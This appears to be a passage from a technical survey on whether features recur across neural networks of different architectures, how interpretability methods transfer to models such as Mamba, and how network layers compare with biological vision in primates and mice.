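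The matches do not seem to be an accident of the procedure. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches, and scrambling the inputs to one model left only about 20 to 100. However, all the models in the 2026 study are transformers, so the study tests differences in training, data and size more than differences in architecture. DINOv3 was an exception even among these transformers. Unlike its predecessor DINOv2, it showed no clear growth in shared units, possibly because its training puts extra constraints on intermediate layers.

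### Dictionaries shared between models

Many features don't have a unit of their own, so some researchers match dictionary features instead. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three vision transformers. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with text, and the third, called ViT, from ImageNet labels. At each training step, an encoder converted one model's activations into a list of feature strengths, and three decoders used that list to reconstruct all three models' activations.

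To measure how evenly a feature is shared, they counted how often it was active in each model. If pᵢ is the fraction of these occurrences that come from model i, the score for M models is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M) / log M

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three models, and log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, if it is active equally often in two and never in the third. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 features, about a sixth of the dictionary, were in the cluster around 1, and few were specific to one model.

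Models can use a feature equally often but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three models used it on the same input. This happened in 27% of feature occurrences in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in ViT. For roughly the 100 most important features, the figure was 50–80%. Features that were often active in all three models at once also tended to be more important. Part of this relationship follows from how the two are measured, because a feature's importance depends on its average strength, and a feature that is active more often has more chances to coincide.

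Some features were active only in DINOv2. They responded to converging perspective lines, rising slopes and the corners of box-shaped objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which compares different views of the same picture. The three models have similar architectures, so this difference is evidence that the training task can determine which features form.

The researchers conclude that training a joint dictionary can also uncover shared features that separate dictionaries miss. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model and looked for directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to those in the joint dictionary. Only 23% of the features had such a counterpart for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. But two autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features, so some of the mismatch is unrelated to sharing.

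*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) aligned DINOv2 with the image and text encoders of CLIP. For each feature, the paper listed the labels of the 50 examples that activated it most in each encoder. It measured the overlap between two lists by adding up the smaller count for each label and dividing by the sum of the larger counts. If one list has 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other has 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67.

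SPARC's average overlap was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder in the same test. However, SPARC adds up the feature strengths from all three encoders before choosing the largest, which forces the encoders to use the same features for each example. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues let each encoder choose its own features, the overlap fell to 0.26. It fell only to 0.73 when they kept the shared choice but stopped training each encoder's features to reconstruct the others. The overlap of 0.80 is therefore mostly a result of the shared choice and doesn't mean that the encoders naturally share 80% of their features.

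The reconstruction results are better evidence that the encoders have a good deal of information in common. Features computed from one encoder explained 41 to 56% of the variance in another, compared with 66 to 73% in their own. This doesn't show that the encoders divide the information into the same features.

### Transformers and Mamba

Comparisons with Mamba test universality across a larger difference in architecture. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and stores what it needs from earlier tokens in a running state. In simplified form, the state after token i is

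hᵢ = aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

where aᵢ sets how much of the old state to keep and bᵢ is what the new token adds. The model computes both from the current token and a few before it. Mamba has no attention, but like a transformer it adds the output of each block to a residual stream.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every block of both models, then ran a million tokens of text through them. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature with the highest correlation. They also made two comparisons within the Pythia architecture, which show how much of the mismatch the change of architecture explains:

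| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed of the autoencoder | 0.81 |
| The random seed of the language model | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Mamba instead of Pythia) | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between the average correlation of 0.74 and a perfect match appears even when the researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same model. Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the language model's seed does. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Repeating the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent language model, supported the result. Single units hardly matched at all.

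Matched features also appeared at about the same relative depth. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to be around Mamba's layer 8.

But the closest matches were mostly simple features that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues think that two such features can have the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most. If so, correlation is too strict a test of similarity for complex features. The lower correlations could also mean that the two models mainly share features for the simplest properties of text.

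They also report that Mamba has a circuit similar to the induction heads of transformers, but that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position later. They traced this delay to a small convolution over neighbouring tokens, which runs before the state update.

### What a correlation leaves open

Two features can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Suppose one network has a unit for dogs' snouts, another has a unit for fur, and each unit is either on or off. Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show dogs with both, ten show fur coats, and the rest show neither snouts nor fur. The correlation between the two units is about 0.95, but a photograph of a hairless dog would turn on only the snout unit.

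Both networks can also make the same mistake. In *Rosetta Neurons*, a matched pair of units responded to dogs' tongues. In one picture the tongue was not visible, but both units were active where it would normally be. They may have learned to detect what usually surrounds a tongue instead. A feature for brown grass in the universal dictionary is a similar case. When Thasarathan and colleagues optimised an image for this feature in each model, the images from some models also contained birds.

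The metamer experiments suggest that two features could also respond the same way to every photograph in a collection and still be insensitive to different changes in an image. They could differ too in their circuits or their effects on the output, which a correlation does not measure.

Shared training data further weakens the evidence. Wang and colleagues chose models trained on the same text collection, the Pile, with the same tokenizer, which helps isolate the effect of architecture. But if commas are frequent in the data, almost any model could learn a comma feature, and a match would reflect the text more than how networks compute. Heap and colleagues even found single-word features in language models with random weights. Most of the vision models in *Rosetta Neurons* were also trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, where dogs and grass often appear together.

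Stronger evidence would come from models trained on different data and tested on new inputs that separate properties that usually occur together. The 2026 matching study partly meets the condition on training data, because its language models come from four families with different training sets. So far, the evidence supports a limited form of universality in which simple, common or important features often recur across models, but many others do not, or at least not in a form that current methods can match.

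### What each method assumes

Whether a method works on a new architecture depends on what it assumes about the model. The table lists the main assumptions, along with the changes that other models require:

| Method | Main assumptions | Where it has worked | Changes for other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | A meaningful unit or direction; an input that can change gradually | Convolutional classifiers; some vision transformers | Different constraints on the image; real examples for text |
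| Network Dissection | Meaningful single units; fixed spatial maps | Convolutional networks | Arrange patch tokens in a grid; use dictionary features for mixed units |
| Reading weights | Meaningful units; connections that do not depend on the input | Selected circuits in InceptionV1 | Record attention or state updates for each input |
| Linear probes | Labels; comparable positions | Convolutional networks and transformers | Choose which token or state to read |
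| Activation patching | Comparable positions in two inputs | Convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba | Allow for strides; choose between stream and state |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that are sparse directions | InceptionV1, transformers, Mamba and RWKV | Train a new dictionary; choose the activations to include |
| Attribution graphs | An additive stream; interactions that researchers can freeze | Language transformers; partly image and diffusion transformers | Build a substitute for other kinds of block |

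Feature visualisation carries over to vision transformers with some work, because researchers can still trace gradients back to the pixels. It still needs safeguards against misleading pictures. Text does not change gradually from one word to another, so for language models researchers mostly study the passages that activate a feature.

Network Dissection needs a map of where in an image a unit is active. In a vision transformer, the patch tokens can provide this map if researchers leave out the class token and registers. But the map may be misleading in late layers, as it would be for the "Despair" feature.

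Reading weights carries over least well, because attention changes the connections between tokens with every input. Many recent language models also have several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In those models, even the connections within a single token depend on the input.

Linear probes depend little on the architecture, since they need only labelled examples and a vector to read. The related tuned lens adds a learned linear correction to the logit lens at every layer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested it on three Mamba models and one RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer.

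The ordinary logit lens did poorly in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens. In those layers, the residual stream is probably still close to the current token's vector, so the lens returns that token instead of a prediction. The problem comes from the shared matrix rather than from recurrence, so a small design choice can affect a method more than a large difference in architecture.

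Activation patching works on any model whose activations researchers can replace. Wang and colleagues cite earlier uses on Mamba, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies a standard circuit problem from transformer research, in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. Choosing what to replace is difficult because patching the running state can change all the information the model has retained from the text so far, while patching the residual stream at one token changes the model's information about that token.

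Sparse autoencoders transfer most easily, because they need only a collection of activations. For the same reason, it is easy to get a plausible dictionary that reveals little about the model, as the results with random networks show. Researchers also have to choose which activations to include, since Mamba has a running state that a dictionary for the residual stream does not cover directly.

Attribution graphs need the most rebuilding. Mamba combines the processing of single tokens and the exchange of information between them in one block, so it has no separate MLP for a transcoder to replace. But its state update becomes linear if the factors aᵢ are frozen. With an empty state at the start and aᵢ = 0.5 throughout, the state after three tokens is

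h₃ = 0.25b₁ + 0.5b₂ + b₃

The numbers 0.25, 0.5 and 1 act much like attention weights, and a graph could use them to divide the credit among the tokens. Each block also multiplies its result by a gate that depends on the input, so researchers would have to freeze the gate too. As with attention, the graph would then not explain why the model kept one token and dropped another. The open questions that Barez and colleagues list for recurrent models include how to trace effects across state updates and whether the states contain superposition.

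### Carrying over a procedure or a finding

A procedure can run on a new model even if the findings from the old one don't hold there. Matching units on DINOv3 produced a count, but without the growth seen in DINOv2. A sparse autoencoder for Mamba produces a list of features, but feature 500 in that list has no connection to feature 500 in a list for Pythia, so researchers have to label the Mamba features again or first match them to Pythia's.

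Aligned dictionaries are meant to let labels from one model apply to another. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested this by using CLIP's text encoder to locate named objects in images through DINOv2, which was trained without text. The average overlap (IoU) between the highlighted region and the object was 0.14, close to the 0.16 that CLIP reached with its own image encoder. Both scores are low, and a specialised object detector reached 0.31. Still, a label from one model evidently helped find the same kind of object in another.

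Whether a circuit carries over depends on how researchers describe it. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't have an induction circuit defined as two attention heads in particular layers, but it can have one defined as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for what stays the same at several levels of description. It cites studies in which an algorithm persisted across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. Similarly, individual dictionary features can differ between training runs even though the subspaces they occupy recur.

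A more abstract description of a circuit is more likely to hold in a new model but less useful for predicting what a specific intervention will do. A researcher who knows only that Mamba has an induction circuit might patch the state update at the token of interest, which would be the natural position to patch in a transformer. Mamba often writes the information one position later, so the patch could have little effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the circuit is missing.

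A finding from one architecture is best treated as a hypothesis about the next. For example, the work on curve detectors in vision transformers repeated the tests with synthetic curves. For the dog-head circuit, the corresponding test would be to look for separate features for left-facing and right-facing heads in a transformer, then check whether strengthening one weakens the other.

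## Comparing network layers with biological vision

Researchers can read every activation and weight in an artificial network. Their recordings of brains are noisy and cover only some neurons, or blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and they seldom know how the neurons connect. Even so, people often cite similarities to the brain as evidence that deep networks build a hierarchy of features. Some of the similarity arises because convolutional networks derive from a model of the visual cortex.

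### Simple cells, complex cells and the neocognitron

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. They found two types of neuron, simple cells and complex cells, as *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes. A simple cell has separate regions where light raises or lowers its activity, and a weighted sum of the light in these regions predicts its response fairly well. Most simple cells prefer edges or gratings (parallel light and dark bands) at one orientation. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it responds strongly to a grating across a wide range of band positions. Researchers call this phase invariance.

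Hubel and Wiesel explained simple and complex cells with a feedforward scheme. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the first step, in which a simple cell receives input from several earlier cells whose receptive fields line up along one orientation. A complex cell then combines the outputs of simple cells that share an orientation.

Suppose four simple cells prefer the same grating at phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a cell with preferred phase p responds to phase φ with ReLU(cos(φ − p)). As the grating moves, each cell's response varies between 0 and 1, but their sum is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. A cell that adds the four responses therefore responds to the grating's orientation almost regardless of its phase.

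The category of complex cells was also loosely defined. According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, Hubel and Wiesel called a neuron complex if it failed their criteria for a simple cell, so the category could include cells with other kinds of invariance.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the scheme into an artificial network that alternates two kinds of layer. Its S-cells detect local features, as simple cells do, and its C-cells tolerate small shifts in the features' positions. The network learned its filters from repeated exposure to a set of patterns, without labels or backpropagation. Afterwards, each C-cell in the last layer responded to only one of the patterns. Fukushima reports that its response did not depend on the pattern's position or on small changes in shape or size.

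Convolutional networks kept the alternation of local filters and pooling but learned the filters by backpropagation. Their tolerance of small shifts, which resembles that of complex cells, is weak evidence of what training discovers, because the designers built it in. Their oriented edge detectors are better evidence of a real parallel with biological vision, since nobody specified them.

### Matching layers to brain areas

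In primates, visual signals pass from V1 through areas such as V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. This route, called the ventral stream, is important for recognising objects. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) optimised networks to recognise objects, then compared them with recordings from monkeys. The last layer best predicted inferotemporal responses, and middle layers best predicted V4 responses. Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and found a similar order in people. Early layers of their network matched early visual areas, and later layers matched later ones.

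Most such comparisons use one of two measures. For linear predictivity, researchers show the same images to the network and the brain and collect the responses in two matrices, X for a layer and Y for a brain area, with one row per image. They choose weights W to minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

where α discourages large weights, and then measure how well XW predicts the responses to new images. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has no weights to fit. Researchers calculate how different the responses to each pair of images are, usually as one minus their correlation. They do this separately for the layer and the brain area and correlate the two sets of differences, much as CKA compares two tables of similarities.

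A linear fit and RSA can strongly disagree. Suppose a layer has one unit with the value 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a weaker unit with the value 0.1 indoors and −0.1 outdoors. A brain area responds only to the setting, with 1 indoors and −1 outdoors. A linear fit can put a weight of 10 on the weaker unit and predict the area perfectly. But if RSA uses squared differences between pairs of the four animal and setting combinations, the correlation between the layer's differences and the area's is about −0.5, because the layer's differences depend mostly on the animal.

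Linear predictivity therefore resembles a linear probe trained to predict brain responses. Like other probes, it can't show that the network uses the information.

### Scores that do not separate models

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second clips. The models included convolutional networks and transformers trained in many ways. For each of 19 visual areas, the researchers picked each model's best layer using one set of clips and scored that layer on another 102 clips.

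V-JEPA 2, a family of video transformers trained without labels, had the highest overall scores on both measures. Two versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one a transformer, were also among the best, as was a transformer trained to predict the 3D structure of scenes. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as equivalent to the best one for an area if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. Most areas had several equivalent models, so a high score is weak evidence about which architecture or training method is more like the brain.

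They also tested whether the models resembled a person's brain as closely as other people's brains do, a standard that Jenelle Feather and colleagues had proposed in 2025 and called the NeuroAI Turing Test. With linear predictivity, the best models reached or passed this level in almost all areas. The standard is lenient, however, because measurement noise in one person's recordings makes them a poor predictor of another person's, while a model's activations have no such noise. Averaging the other nine people's responses gave a substantially higher standard. The models also had more room for improvement under RSA, where the top V-JEPA 2 model reached 57% of the brain-to-brain score in V1 and only 30% in a face-related area of the ventral stream.

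To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues looked at how well a single layer matches every area, not just the one it is supposed to model. They call this list of scores an alignment pattern. The reference is the pattern for the same area in another person. The following invented scores show how it works for V1:

| Compared with a person's brain | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
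| V1 of another person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Layer of model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer of model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The two models score equally on V1, but model A's pattern correlates with the reference at 1 and model B's at about −0.67. Model B's layer matches the face area better than it matches V1, which would be odd for a layer that works like V1.

The real patterns were very consistent between people. For six areas, they also resembled, more than chance would predict, the pattern of anatomical connections measured in a separate group of 1,065 people. No model resembled the brains as closely as the brains resembled each other. The models with the highest ordinary scores often had poor patterns, and requiring both a good score and a good pattern ruled out V-JEPA 2 for most areas.

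The test needs both requirements because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so on correlation alone model A would pass with half the expected similarity. Even with both, the test compares whole layers with whole areas, so a model could reproduce the pattern using quite different features.

### Which part of the response a model predicts

A network with random weights can sometimes predict brain responses about as well as a trained one. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined such cases using eight people's fMRI responses to 515 photographs, in areas from V1 to V4. Each person had seen every photograph several times. To find directions in the brain's response that recur across viewings, the researchers split the repeats into two halves and predicted the responses in one half from those in the other. On average, three directions had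 about 89% of the total weight.

They then checked whether a network's predicted responses can vary along these directions. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the predicted responses, the coverage of a brain direction u is ‖Qᵀu‖². Coverage is 1 if u lies entirely within that span and 0 if u is perpendicular to it.

In 29 cases, a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture predicted with nearly equal accuracy. In 21 of these, the trained network covered more of the reproducible directions, and only a tenth of equally accurate pairs of human brains differed by more. So learned features make a network's predictions more like the brain's, even when accuracy is nearly the same. High accuracy could come largely from the architecture and the statistics of the images.

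Nakamura and colleagues caution that good coverage applies only to the area, dataset and fitting method tested and doesn't make a whole model brain-like. Their directions are also unlabelled, so although they can show that a network misses part of V4's response, they can't show whether that part concerns curves, colours or something else.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Early comparisons suggested that networks that recognise objects more accurately also better predict responses in the inferotemporal cortex. But in 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as accuracy on ImageNet rose further, networks became worse at predicting these responses and relied on different parts of the images.

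Höfling and colleagues relate this to the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks should leave fewer solutions and so make networks and brains more alike. They suggest that recent gains in accuracy may come from solutions unlike the brain's. The earlier correlation may have reflected general-purpose features suited to natural images, which networks and brains would both acquire whatever strategy they used to recognise objects. This explanation seems plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

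In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a broader objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argued that benchmarks score networks on their predictions for sets of images in which many properties vary together, whereas psychologists test explanations by changing one property at a time. For example, if shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of photographs, a network that detects only texture can explain 81% of the variance in a brain area that responds only to shape. Pictures such as the cat with an elephant's skin would show that the network and the brain area respond to different properties. They also argued that networks fail to reproduce many findings from experiments on human vision.

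The journal published replies alongside the article. Some defenders answered that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so the failure of particular networks does not refute the approach. Others wanted the psychological findings added to the benchmarks. Both groups accept that current networks fail in serious ways, and neither treats a high score on natural photographs as sufficient evidence that networks and biological vision share a mechanism.

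### Comparing components instead of whole areas

Rotating a layer's activations barely affects linear predictivity or RSA, so neither measure can show whether a network and a brain divide information into the same features. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, developed a measure that does depend on this division. They used fMRI recordings from four people to compare the ventral stream with the dorsal stream, which helps guide actions, and the lateral stream, which processes motion and social information.

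They first approximated each pathway's responses as a sum of 20 components with no negative values, which favours components that are active for only some images. The ventral stream's components included ones for faces, places, bodies, food and text, and the lateral stream's included ones for social interactions, implied motion and hand actions. The dorsal stream's components were harder to interpret.

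Their measure, sparse component alignment, links two images if both activate the same component most strongly. The researchers repeated the decomposition 50 times and recorded how often each pair of images was linked. They did the same for a network and correlated the two sets of results. These are the scores for AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
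| Linear predictivity | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

By linear predictivity, AlexNet is a slightly better model of the dorsal stream than of the ventral stream, although it learned only to recognise objects. By the new measure, it matches the ventral stream clearly better than the other two streams, which it matches about as well as an untrained network does. Five other trained networks gave similar results.

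Marvi and colleagues conclude that networks and the ventral stream share axes of tuning. That conclusion may be too strong, because matching the components one to one gave only modest similarity in all three streams. Two systems can group images in similar ways without having the same individual features. The images were also all still photographs, which are a poor test of pathways that deal with movement and action.

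Sparse autoencoders allow an even finer comparison. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained one for each layer of six vision models and searched for the dictionary feature that best matched each voxel in eight people's brains. The best match for any voxel had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average across voxels was only about 0.24. The researchers standardised both sets of responses, so an average match accounts for roughly 6% of the variance in a voxel and the best match for 58%.

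Noise explains part of the gap. Even predictors that could combine many features reached an average of only 0.34. A voxel also contains many neurons, so there is no reason to expect a single feature to match it. The matches are more convincing in brain areas known to respond most to a particular category. In a transformer version of CLIP, the features that best matched face, body, scene, word and food areas responded to pictures of those things. This shows that both the network and the brain distinguish these categories, but they could do so in different ways.

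### Texture boundaries in the visual cortex of mice

The best evidence for a shared feature comes from single neurons. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked which changes to an image leave a neuron's response high. On the first day, they showed 5,100 photographs to an awake mouse and recorded thousands of neurons in V1. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses. After correcting for noise, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the responses to new photographs.

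They then used the trained networks in place of the mouse. For each neuron, they optimised one image to produce the highest predicted response, as in feature visualisation. Starting from this image, they generated 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at or above 85% of the peak. On a later day, they tested the predictions by showing these images to the same neurons in the living mouse.

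For simulated simple cells, the method produced nearly identical images, and for simulated complex cells it produced gratings with different phases, as it should. Many real neurons fell between the two. They needed a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field but responded to many different pieces of the same texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

In the live test, across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced an average of 75% of the peak response, compared with the predicted 85%. Control images produced weaker responses, even though they were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were. Randomly changed versions of the best image produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar patches of natural photographs produced 63%. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change and not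 only on its size.

Another live experiment tested the division into two parts. Images that combined the fixed pattern with random pieces of the texture produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. When the texture filled the whole receptive field, the response fell to 31%. Replacing the fixed pattern with pieces of other photographs reduced it to 55%.

In about 77% of neurons, the shift-tolerant part preferred finer patterns than the fixed part did. Ding and colleagues liken this to the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth patterns on the other. Olah and colleagues had described those detectors in 2020, well before this result, and the search in mice was only for varied images that excite a neuron. Both facts make it less likely that the researchers found the parallel because they were looking for it.

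The claim that the neurons detect object boundaries has weaker support, because it was tested only in the trained networks. Ding and colleagues took outlines of birds from labelled photographs and filled the bird and the background with different gratings. For 99% of the modelled neurons, the most effective image contained a boundary, compared with well under half of simulated simple and complex cells. But a convolutional network made these predictions, and it might respond to such artificial images differently from a mouse. A network of this kind also generated the images for the live tests, but those tests checked its predictions against recordings, and a different architecture and a different way of generating images gave similar results.

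Images that excite these neurons strongly are also rare. Of 41 million patches of natural photographs, only 0.006% reached 85% of the peak response in the model. The images that excite a neuron most may therefore be of little use for understanding its ordinary activity, as with the top-activating images of a network unit.

### Wiring between the neurons

Ding and colleagues also tested whether neurons with more invariance receive input from neurons with less, as Hubel and Wiesel's scheme predicts. They used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with an electron microscopy map of its connections. They analysed 706 connected pairs, in which 19 neurons send signals to 570 others. For comparison, they used pairs whose fibres run close together without connecting.

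They measured invariance by how much a neuron's varied images differ from one another. On this index, which is about 0 for ideal simple cells and 1 for ideal complex cells, the receiving neuron in a connected pair scored 0.16 higher on average than the sending neuron. In the control pairs, the difference was 0.14. The gap of 0.02 is just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but most of the increase appears without any connection. The 19 sending neurons probably had low invariance, so almost any neighbour would have scored higher.

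In a second result that fits the same scheme, neurons with lower invariance formed more connections for each millimetre that their fibres ran alongside another neuron's. This is useful but preliminary evidence for a hierarchy, because it depends on the same 19 neurons and on invariance measured in a model.

The result also does not show that the mouse computes its boundary feature in the same way as InceptionV1. Researchers read the network's circuit from its weights. For the mouse, they would have to identify the inputs to a bipartite neuron and show that those inputs are arranged as they are in the network.

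### Feedback and visual experience

An ordinary image classifier passes each picture through its layers once. In the cortex, neurons also exchange signals with others in the same area and receive feedback from later areas. A response in V1 can therefore depend partly on what later areas have computed. Because fMRI tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds, it mixes the first pass of signals with the feedback that follows.

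Recurrence makes it hard to match brain areas to network layers. A recurrent circuit that runs for five steps does the same computation as five network layers with shared weights, so one brain area could match several layers. The connections in the MICrONS analysis all lie within a single cortical layer of V1. If these connections build up invariance, part of the hierarchy lies inside an area that most comparisons treat as one stage.

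Brains and networks also learn from different experience. A typical ImageNet classifier sees the same labelled photographs many times, while a young animal sees a continuous scene as it moves around, almost always without labels. This difference may matter more than architecture. Höfling and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Colin Conwell and colleagues in which very different architectures reached similar brain scores, and the variety of the training images had the most consistent influence on those scores. But training on video is not enough to close the gap, given how poorly V-JEPA 2 reproduced the relations between areas.

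### Whether brains could use backpropagation

Backpropagation uses the later weights to calculate the correction to an early weight. In the small network from the earlier training example, the gradient of the first weight was 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, where the first 2 is the output error, 3 is the later weight and the last 2 is the input. A biological connection carries signals in one direction, so a separate feedback connection would have to deliver the error. It is not clear how that connection could have the same strength as the forward one. The feedback would also have to convey the error without disrupting the activity that represents the image.

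The feedback connection may not need to copy the later weight exactly. If its strength were 1 instead of 3, the correction would be based on 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 instead of 12. The sign would be the same, so a small step would still reduce the loss. With a strength of −1, the correction would have the opposite sign and push the weight in the wrong direction. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks can learn even with fixed random feedback, because the forward weights gradually align with it.

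In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that cortical feedback could slightly shift the activity of earlier neurons towards values that would give a better output. Each neuron could then adjust its connections using the difference between its activity with and without the feedback. This would approximate backpropagation with information available at the neuron. The paper does not establish that the cortex learns this way.

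Similar features don't show that the brain and a deep network learn in the same way, because different learning rules can produce them. The neocognitron built a hierarchy without backpropagation, and CLAPP builds one with a separate loss for each layer. V1 and a trained network may both have edge detectors simply because these work well for the kind of images both process.

### Inferences that hold up

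Features found in a network can guide the search for similar features in a brain. High-low frequency detectors, known from a classifier, are the best example so far because recordings from living neurons show a close counterpart. The evidence for this match depends on those recordings, and it covers the images that most strongly activate the feature but not the circuit that produces it.

A network can also be useful for studying neurons without explaining how they work. Ding and colleagues used a network with only three convolutional layers in its core, fitted to the neurons' responses. The network doesn't have to resemble the circuits of V1 to find images that excite a neuron. Höfling and colleagues distinguish models that predict brain responses from models that share the brain's computations, and argue that showing shared computations requires stricter tests, including causal ones.

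It is much riskier to assign a layer to a visual area, for example by calling a middle layer "the network's V4" and assuming findings about V4 apply to it. The match may come from a few strong directions or from general image statistics, and the same layer may match other areas just as well. Model metamers are another reason for caution, because a network can respond the same way to two images that look obviously different to people.

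Neuroscience can also supply hypotheses about a network's features. If a dictionary feature matches a voxel in a face area, it is reasonable to test whether the feature detects faces. But the evidence that the area prefers faces comes from experiments on people, so the feature has to be tested separately, for example by showing the network faces with the eyes and mouth in the wrong places. Ablating the feature can then show whether later layers use it.
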